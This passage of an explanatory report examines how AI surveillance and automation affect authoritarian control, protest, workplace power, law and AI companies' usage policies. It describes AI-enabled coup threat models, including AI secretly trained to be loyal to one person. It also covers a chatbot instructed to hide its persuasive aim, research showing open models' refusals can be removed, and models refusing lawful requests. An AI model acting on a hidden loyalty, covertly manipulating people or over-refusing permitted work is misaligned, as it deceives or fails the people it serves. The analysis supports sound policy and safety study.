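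The codes were more like automatic checkpoints than AI, and officials had chosen whom to stop. The codes kept some depositors away for a few weeks. But using them this way caused national outrage, probably because nearly everyone in China had a code that could turn red. On 10 July about a thousand depositors protested in Zhengzhou. Men in plain clothes beat them and dragged them away. The next day the authorities promised to start repaying people with smaller deposits, which removed much of the reason for another protest.

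The White Paper protests that November were much larger. A fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that Covid barriers had delayed rescuers. Within days people were protesting on dozens of university campuses and in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities with dense camera networks. Some called for Xi Jinping to step down.

Surveillance didn't give the police enough warning to prevent this, but it helped them afterwards. Some protesters had covered their faces, but the police still phoned or visited them because their phones had been near a demonstration. Officers also stopped people in the street and searched their phones for foreign apps. Large numbers of police occupied the protest sites, and on 7 December the government abandoned most of its Covid controls. Policing, fear and this concession together ended the protests, and it is hard to say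 how much each contributed.

Beraja and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because AI can make a local dispute less likely to turn into a protest and still fail to prevent protests when people in many cities learn of the same event on the same day.

### Iran's cameras and the killings of January 2026

Iran has used cameras to enforce its headscarf rule, which millions of women openly break. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini died after the morality police detained her over her headscarf, and protests followed across the country. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that security forces had killed as many as 551 protesters. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves. The mission later described a phone app that let police and approved volunteers report the number plate of a car carrying a woman without a headscarf. The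 owner then received a warning by text message and could lose the car after further reports.

This spared the government many of the street arrests that had set off the protests. Many women received warnings, and some temporarily lost their cars. But by 2025 large numbers of women in Tehran and other cities were going out bareheaded. The government had also suspended a harsher dress law, apparently because it feared more unrest. The authorities could easily detect the offence with cameras but weren't willing to punish everyone they detected.

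In late December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran began protesting about the collapse of the currency, and demonstrations soon spread across the country. On 8 January the authorities cut off the internet and much of the phone network. Over the next two days, security forces shot huge numbers of protesters.

Iran's government reported 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces. The Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group, had counted about 7,000 by February. Other estimates ran into the tens of thousands, but the blackout made them very hard to check.

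The killings ended the mass demonstrations within days. Years of camera enforcement hadn't deterred people from protesting, and it is unclear how much facial recognition helped with the arrests that followed. The blackout may have made surveillance harder, since people who are offline leave fewer traces. The government relied on armed men who were willing to shoot, and there were no reports of large units refusing.

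### Seeing is not enforcing

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats new powers to see what people are doing, but they still need people to carry out their threats, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. The title borrows a term from the delivery business, where the "last mile" from the local depot to the customer's door is often the most expensive part of the journey.

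The deterrence condition is p × F > g, where p is the chance of punishment, F is the penalty and g is the gain from breaking the rule. The chance of punishment is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that somebody acts on it. Suppose that breaking a rule gains someone 10 and the penalty is 100. If cameras catch every breach but officers act on only one in twenty, the expected penalty is 5, which is less than the gain and so too low to deter them. Better cameras can't raise it because every breach is already caught, but it would rise to 15 if officers acted on three times as many reports.

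How much of a problem the last mile is depends on the penalty.

| Penalty | What software can do | What still takes people |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Identify the offender and take money from a bank account | Collecting from those without accounts |
| Travel ban | Refuse to sell a ticket | Stopping someone who goes by car |
| Confiscating a car | Find the car | Towing and guarding it |
| Arrest | Locate the person | Officers and jailers |
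| Breaking up a crowd | Count and identify protesters | Police or soldiers who will use force |

Golden Shield automates surveillance but relies on human enforcers. When a person on a police blacklist buys a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the journey.

Software couldn't clear a crowd of 100,000 from a square, but it could fine everyone in the crowd the next morning, which might keep many of them at home the following week. The last-mile argument, that AI surveillance still needs human enforcers, is therefore strong for mass uprisings but much weaker for everyday obedience, especially in countries where people pay, travel and work through systems that the government can block.

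### When enforcers refuse

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They attribute this partly to nonviolent movements attracting larger and more varied crowds, which are more likely to include people whom soldiers and police know. When Serbians overthrew Slobodan Milošević in 2000, for example, many police officers ignored orders to use force.

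Defection by the security forces was strongly associated with success, but it can also be a result of that success, since soldiers have good reason to abandon a ruler who already seems to be losing. Refusal has thresholds, as protest does, because a soldier who refuses alone can expect severe punishment, but a ruler can hardly punish a whole division.

Rulers can make enforcers less likely to refuse orders by choosing people who believe in the regime or owe their careers to it, as Iran does with the Revolutionary Guards. In 1979, the shah depended instead on an army with many conscripts. Rulers can also hire foreigners. Gunitsky (2026) writes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid half a billion dollars in 2011 for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts.

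AI gives regimes the option of stopping protests before any soldier has to decide whether to use force. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) warns that digital technologies give movements fewer opportunities to win over a regime's loyalists. Russia shows how this could happen. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that facial recognition had played a part in hundreds of arrests, according to an article published with the Human Rights Foundation. Police first used it to find people who had already demonstrated, but after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they also used it to intercept people on their way to protests. An officer probably finds it easier to detain one person at a station than to fire into a crowd, and may never learn how many others would have come.

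This is a serious objection to relying on human enforcers as a safeguard. They may refuse to commit a massacre but willingly make the small arrests that keep a regime from needing one.

AI can also monitor the enforcers. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians couldn't fully observe them. AI can now combine records from separate systems to help leaders identify disloyal officials.

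But officials can resist being monitored. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Gunitsky reports that local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it was watching. The officials were defending their own interests, so their resistance doesn't show that they would also have protected dissidents.

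Protesters can use AI too. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) argues that it helps activists organize and makes corruption harder to hide. During the 2020 protests in Belarus, an activist demonstrated software that could identify riot police despite their masks. Officers who expect to be named might hesitate to beat people, or become more determined to keep the regime in power because they fear what would happen to them if it fell.

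Nonviolent campaigns have become less successful. Chenoweth calculated in 2020 that fewer than 34% of campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, down from a peak of about 65% in the 1990s. Breza Race Maksimovic and Jamila Raqib write in the *Journal of Democracy*'s October 2026 issue that regimes have adapted their repression and movements must adapt too. AI can't explain much of the decline, since success rates were already falling before most governments had AI surveillance.

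### Replacing the people who could refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how rulers could go further and replace soldiers and officials with AI systems and robots. A small group, or even one person, could then take power without persuading anybody else.

They describe three dangers. A head of state could openly have AI systems built for the army and civil service that put the leader's orders above the law. Someone who helps to develop AI could secretly train it to be loyal to them, and it might pass that loyalty on to later systems it helps to build. The leaders of an AI company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, for example by finding ways to disable military computers. The same technology would let an existing ruler survive a revolt, so the argument that conformity could become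 permanent depends heavily on this technology.

Partial automation could remove most of the protection that human conscience provides, because a ruler who needs fewer people can send only those willing to fire on a crowd. Suppose that a country has 100,000 soldiers and police, of whom 5,000 are willing. The ruler can't put down an uprising if doing so takes 50,000 people, but can if drones and automated command systems reduce the number needed to 4,000.

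Gunitsky, who wrote about this with Bruce Schneier, thinks a ruler who replaced human enforcers with AI would depend on engineers instead. Engineers have to maintain and retrain the systems, and rulers can't judge their work. During a coup, the engineers could delay an alert or make a recognition system fail. Gunitsky compares them to the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose new ones. Russia has treated its technology workers as people it depends on. When they began to leave in 2022, it subsidized their mortgages and exempted them from conscription.

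Suppose that 50 engineers can each sabotage a ruler's surveillance system alone, and that each independently has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one will is about 64%. If the engineers work in fixed pairs and both members must approve every change, sabotage requires both to turn, and the chance of that happening in any of the 25 pairs is about 1%. Engineers can conspire, so the real risk would be higher. But a ruler can supervise 50 engineers far more closely than 100,000 soldiers, and can pay each of them much more.

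Soldiers each decide whether to shoot, while drones running the same program effectively act on a single decision. Relying on drones therefore protects the ruler from a gradual loss of support, but it makes a single act of sabotage, or a hidden loyalty in the program, much more dangerous because it could affect every drone.

Most autocrats would also have to rent advanced AI from abroad. Gunitsky points out that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre that the United Arab Emirates is building. In June 2026, a US order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everybody until the end of the month. A regime with enough computers of its own could avoid the risk of losing access by running downloadable models on them, if it could accept somewhat weaker AI.

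### How far replacement has gone

By late 2026, governments had automated surveillance and paperwork far more than physical force. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes AI taking over police tasks while officers sit in command centres, which is consistent with the shift towards desk jobs that Beraja and colleagues found. But those officers can still ignore an alert or decline to send a patrol.

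According to Gunitsky, Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are only announcements, and a government could automate half its operations without automating the jobs that matter in a revolt. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence wouldn't necessarily produce a bureaucracy without people.

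Replacing people with AI already matters politically in some cases. The head of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, has said that some of its presenters are AI-generated. Gunitsky notes that such presenters can't interrupt the news with an anti-war sign, as the journalist Marina Ovsyannikova did in 2022.

Armed force is less automated than surveillance. Drones have transformed the war in Ukraine, but people still supply and repair them and choose most of the targets. Police patrol robots can film people, broadcast warnings and call for help, but human officers still have to arrest anyone who resists, search buildings and guard prisoners. The most worrying near-term possibility is therefore a smaller, more loyal human force with far better equipment, which could exist long before a robot army.

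### Staff who can strike, leave or leak

Companies can't use violence against their employees, so they depend on cooperation even more than governments do. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. By refusing to cooperate, staff can restrain a company's leaders or protect them from the board that is supposed to oversee them.

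Employees lose much of their leverage when an employer can do without them. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking US air traffic controllers. Supervisors, military controllers and controllers who hadn't joined the strike kept many flights running, though it took years to train enough replacements. AI could give other employers replacements much faster.

If all 100 workers at a call centre strike, nobody answers the phones. If AI handles 80% of the calls and 20 workers handle the rest, a strike by those workers stops only a fifth of the calls. But if three engineers keep the AI running, they may be able to stop the other four fifths. AI therefore takes bargaining power from most of the staff and gives some of it to a few specialists, who are usually well paid and may have little in common with the others.

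Leaks are more likely when more people know what a company is doing. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave regulators and journalists thousands of pages of internal documents about the harm its services could do. A company that gives more work to AI needs fewer people who might see such documents, and it can use AI to search access records for anyone who reads more than their job requires. But automated work leaves detailed logs, so one person with access to them could reveal far more than a worker who saw only part of the operation.

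Leaving is the hardest of the three for an employer to prevent, because it needs no secrecy or coordination. But it puts pressure on the company only if the person is hard to replace, and changing jobs is worthwhile only if the new employer treats people better.

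## Can law and AI developers limit these uses?

Laws in Europe and California now forbid some of the ways employers could use AI to control their staff, and several AI companies forbid customers from using their models for surveillance or political manipulation. These limits restrict employers more than governments, because a government can exempt itself from its own laws. Anyone with enough computers can also run a downloadable model, and its developer can't cut them off.

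### Europe's bans

The EU's AI Act bans nine practices, and eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The two that matter most here forbid harmful manipulation and inferring people's emotions at work or in education. They apply to companies that sell AI and to organizations that use it, including public employers and schools. National regulators enforce them. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking the newest ban as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the other eight.

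The emotion ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes. According to *Forbudt brug af AI*, a guide from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the ban also covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a voice or a facial expression, and doesn't count tiredness or pain as emotions. So a call centre can't use AI to judge from an employee's voice whether she is angry, but a mining company can monitor its drivers for fatigue. A language model that reads staff emails and reports who sounds resentful falls outside the ban, because email text isn't biometric data.

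The Act has a similar gap for political views. It bans using biometric data to deduce someone's political opinions or union membership, which would cover guessing them from a photograph, but it does not ban deducing them from what people write. European data protection law restricts that, with exceptions. The Act is therefore stricter about reading emotions from faces, which AI does badly, than about reading text, which language models do well.

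The manipulation ban applies only when an AI system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An employer's chatbot that openly argued against joining a union, using accurate facts, wouldn't fall under the ban. Covert persuasion might be deceptive enough, but a regulator would also have to show significant harm. That would be hard if the effect was as small as the one Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks.

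Enforcement has barely begun. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) announced in September that the Danish agency had finished its first inspections, which included telemarketing companies. UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock*, a polemical trade-press article, complained that vendors were still selling emotion recognition and predicted the first major case later in 2026. No regulator seems to have announced a fine under the emotion-recognition ban by early December.

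### California's four laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SB 951 requires employers to disclose when AI is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, and AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. The other two laws deal more directly with control.

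SB 947 applies from 1 July 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must

- have a person check the result against other evidence or the data behind it,
- drop the result if that person can't confirm it or finds it misleading,
- tell the employee in writing that it used the system, and whom to contact,
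- describe the employee's own data that the system used, if asked.

The law also forbids retaliation against employees who use these rights. If it emerges in court that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't rely primarily on the system. This should help workers who can't see how the software works.

The human check could easily become a formality. The law lets the reviewer confirm a score using the same data that produced it, so a reviewer may repeat the software's mistake, as a second language model often would. The notice also comes only with the decision, so employers don't have to tell workers that software is assessing them until it has contributed to a punishment. According to Lansing, the labour coalition behind *Bossware Comes to California* wants workers to know when and how employers use such software, and to have a right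 to appeal.

The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $50 of a manager's time, skipping it saves money whenever the chance of a penalty is below 10%. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which strengthens the deterrent, but only the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law. Earlier versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) would have let workers sue for themselves. They also covered "workers", and the change to "employees" may have removed protection from drivers whom app companies treat as contractors.

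California's AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) sets no start date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed this year. Unlike the European ban, it isn't limited to biometric data, so it would probably cover software that infers anger from emails. It would probably also be illegal in California too for Burger King's headset assistant to judge workers' moods from their tone. However, the law allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety", and employers may argue that this permits some emotion tracking.

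Neither law stops an employer from trying to identify disloyal staff. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a draft of AB 1883 would have banned inferring whether workers were engaged in legally protected activity, which includes union organizing. The final version doesn't include that ban. SB 947 forbids employers to "predict and take adverse action against" workers for exercising their legal rights. This seems to leave employers free to make the prediction as long as they don't act on it, and a worker who later loses a promotion would find it hard to show that the employer had acted on it.

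Politics explains some of these gaps. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947, citing compliance costs and penalties. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 for its "overly broad restrictions", according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Even so, Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new laws a breakthrough because employers had faced no rules on electronic monitoring before (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

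### When the state writes the law

Both California laws apply to state and local governments as employers, but not to the federal government, so they wouldn't have stopped anyone from searching federal employees' messages for hostility to the president. They also exempt some defence and aircraft work where federal requirements make the software reasonably necessary.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has exceptions for terrorist threats and some serious crimes. Its ban on AI that reads emotions covers schools and workplaces but not police stations or borders. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) points out that Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence and law enforcement altogether. Chinese law requires AI companies to censor.

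A higher authority can sometimes restrain a government, as the EU is supposed to restrain its members. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Digital rights groups argued that this would violate the AI Act. But the Act's ban covers live identification, and police who compared photographs with a database days later might not violate it. In June a huge crowd marched through Budapest despite the law. The police later said they wouldn't pursue the participants, apparently more because of the crowd's size than because of European law.

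### Telling people that a chatbot wants to persuade them

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. In the week before the rule took effect, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested whether knowing this protects people. The researchers had 1,500 British adults talk with the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, and randomly varied what participants were told about the chatbot.

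| What people were told | Average change in opinion (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That they were talking with AI | 13.1 points |
| That they were talking with AI, what it would argue for, and its instructions, including the one to hide its aim | 6.3 points |

The label that met the EU's requirement had no noticeable effect, and the experiment ruled out one larger than 3.7 points. Even without a label, 98–99% of people knew they were talking with AI. Revealing the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved its influence. This disclosure also led people to argue back more, rate the conversation as more manipulative and favour stronger penalties for the campaign.

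The experiment tested one model, on issues the researchers chose because AI had already proved persuasive on them. The warning revealed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the chatbot's aim or its instruction to hide that aim mattered more. People may also stop paying attention to such warnings once they see them every day.

Outside an experiment, disclosing a chatbot's purpose lets people leave before the conversation starts, but a conscript or an employee in a compulsory session can't leave. The experiment was a mild version of this situation because participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, and those who knew the chatbot's purpose still moved 6.3 points. The researchers note that disclosure adds little where the purpose is already obvious, as it often would be when an employer orders staff to discuss a union vote with its chatbot. Such sessions might therefore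 start closer to the smaller effect found with disclosure, whether or not staff are warned.

A warning might even help an institution get compliance. If the institution keeps the transcripts, employees who are told that the chatbot is meant to win their support for a reorganization also learn which answer is safe. They might be less convinced but more willing to pretend to agree.

The EU rule requires companies to disclose only that a chatbot is AI. A rule requiring them to disclose its purpose would bind whoever deployed the chatbot, but it would fail if they lied, so the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. Not all regulators are ready for the existing rule. In August, Denmark had not yet named a national authority to supervise it, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026).

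### What AI companies forbid

AI companies use contracts to limit what customers may do with their models, and they train the models to refuse some requests. The published rules of three leading companies differ considerably. The table draws on Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 and its constitution for Claude of January 2026, OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 and its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), and Google's prohibited use policy of December 2024.

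| Company | Surveillance | Political persuasion | Helping a group seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Bans tracking people without consent and identifying content for governments to censor | Allows political discussion but bans deception and the targeting of voters | Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control |
| OpenAI | Bans social scoring, and inferring emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons | Bans campaigning and lobbying | No rule in these terms, but rules out persecution, mass surveillance and eroding civic participation |
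| Google | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive | No separate rule |

OpenAI's rule on emotions follows the EU's wording closely, so customers in countries without such a law now face similar limits. But rules that depend on consent give employees little protection, because an employer can make consent a condition of the job. And a rule against political campaigning doesn't obviously cover a company using AI to persuade its staff to accept a pay cut.

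Anthropic's constitution deals most directly with the danger that AI could replace the people who might refuse an order. It asks Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, as some soldiers and officials would, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the power is gained fairly, remains subject to courts and elections, and is exercised openly. These are hard to judge for a model that sees only one task. The constitution also applies only to general-use Claude models, not to some specialized ones.

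In September 2026, Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep its own AI from lying, hiding its plans or seeking power, according to Computerworld's *Her er Microsofts nye AI-regler* (2026). The code addresses AI that pursues its own aims, but an honest and obedient system could still help an employer or a general control other people.

### Do companies and models refuse?

Companies have cut off some users. In 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that seemed to be linked to the Chinese government. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the police considered high-risk. OpenAI found no sign that its models had been used to run such a system. Its reports show that it sometimes looks for this kind of use, but outsiders can't tell how much it misses.

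Outsiders discovered the best-known case. In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's services in September. By then the unit had reportedly begun moving the data elsewhere. A company that withdraws its service can't stop the customer from finding another supplier.

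A developer can refuse a powerful government's demands, but the government can punish it for refusing. In early 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Within about a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

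There is less evidence about whether models refuse such requests. The chatbot in the disclosure experiment ran on one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Terra, and it argued for political positions while instructed to hide its aim. A model can receive identical instructions in a harmless experiment and a real campaign, so it can't easily follow a rule that depends on who is asking. Sorting complaints by topic is also the same task whether a company wants to fix problems or find troublemakers. An institution can also divide a suspicious project into ordinary tasks and give the model one at a time.

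Models can also refuse lawful requests, as the American models that Liu and colleagues tested did with some requests concerning China. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of how often models refuse to help an institution screen its members for loyalty or write a compulsory course designed to persuade them. Researchers could run one cheaply by giving models the same request while varying the institution and the stated purpose.

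### Models that anyone can download

All these controls weaken once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see requests or cut off access. A licence may still forbid surveillance, but enforcing it against a foreign police force is nearly impossible.

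Users can remove an open model's trained refusals. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open chat models and found that refusals depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. Removing that pattern made the models answer most harmful requests, with little damage to their other abilities. Users can also adapt an open model for a new purpose, such as persuasion.

Regulators can act before release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the Commission can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Banning open models would also harm dissent, since these models let people run an assistant that no company or censor can watch or switch off.

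### Designing systems that are harder to misuse

Sania and colleagues compared six systems to learn which features make AI useful for authoritarian control. They chose American licence-plate cameras, British facial-recognition vans, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, an Israeli system for identifying military targets, the policing platform in Xinjiang, and facial-recognition payments on the Moscow metro. They traced each from conception to current use, mostly through investigative reports, audits and official documents.

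The same features appeared in both democracies and autocracies. Several systems combined data that people had given for unrelated purposes. Moscow presented its metro payment system as convenient, but by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Officials also arrested past protesters before major holidays, before any protest had happened.

Human checks were often a formality. The Israeli army said analysts verified the targets that its Lavender system recommended. According to press investigations, some analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was male, although the system was wrong about 10% of the time. American police must record why they search the licence-plate database, but many entries are too vague to audit. SB 947 relies on the same kind of human review and could fail in the same way.

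These uses don't always require advanced AI or central control. In Xinjiang, cameras and other sensors collected data in sophisticated ways, but simple rules determined who was detained. Businesses, neighbourhood associations and police forces operate the American cameras separately, so it is hard to say who is responsible when someone misuses them.

The paper advises developers to assume that governments will repurpose their systems, and to build in technical limits instead of relying on users to follow instructions. It advises lawmakers to require more openness, limit how agencies share data and how long they keep it, and set minimum standards before a trial begins. Amsterdam's welfare-fraud software shows why standards help. It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than others and performed worse than the existing process, so officials abandoned it. It was the only one of the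 six systems that officials formally dismantled.

This is thin evidence about causes, because the researchers picked systems that already worried people and didn't study features that might prevent abuse. They can't show that a system without the listed features would have been safer. Bernard (2026) also notes in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* that the Chinese and Russian systems were the ones used to control information and arrest people preemptively, while ineffective safeguards were more of a problem in the American and Israeli systems.

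Design limits constrain only people who accept them when they build or buy a system. A government that wants to track its opponents will order software without the limits, or have its engineers remove them. Limits are more useful when the builders mean well but someone else may later take control. If a city deletes its licence-plate records after 30 days, a new government can't use them to find out who attended last year's protests. It could change the deletion rule, but that wouldn't recover the records already deleted.
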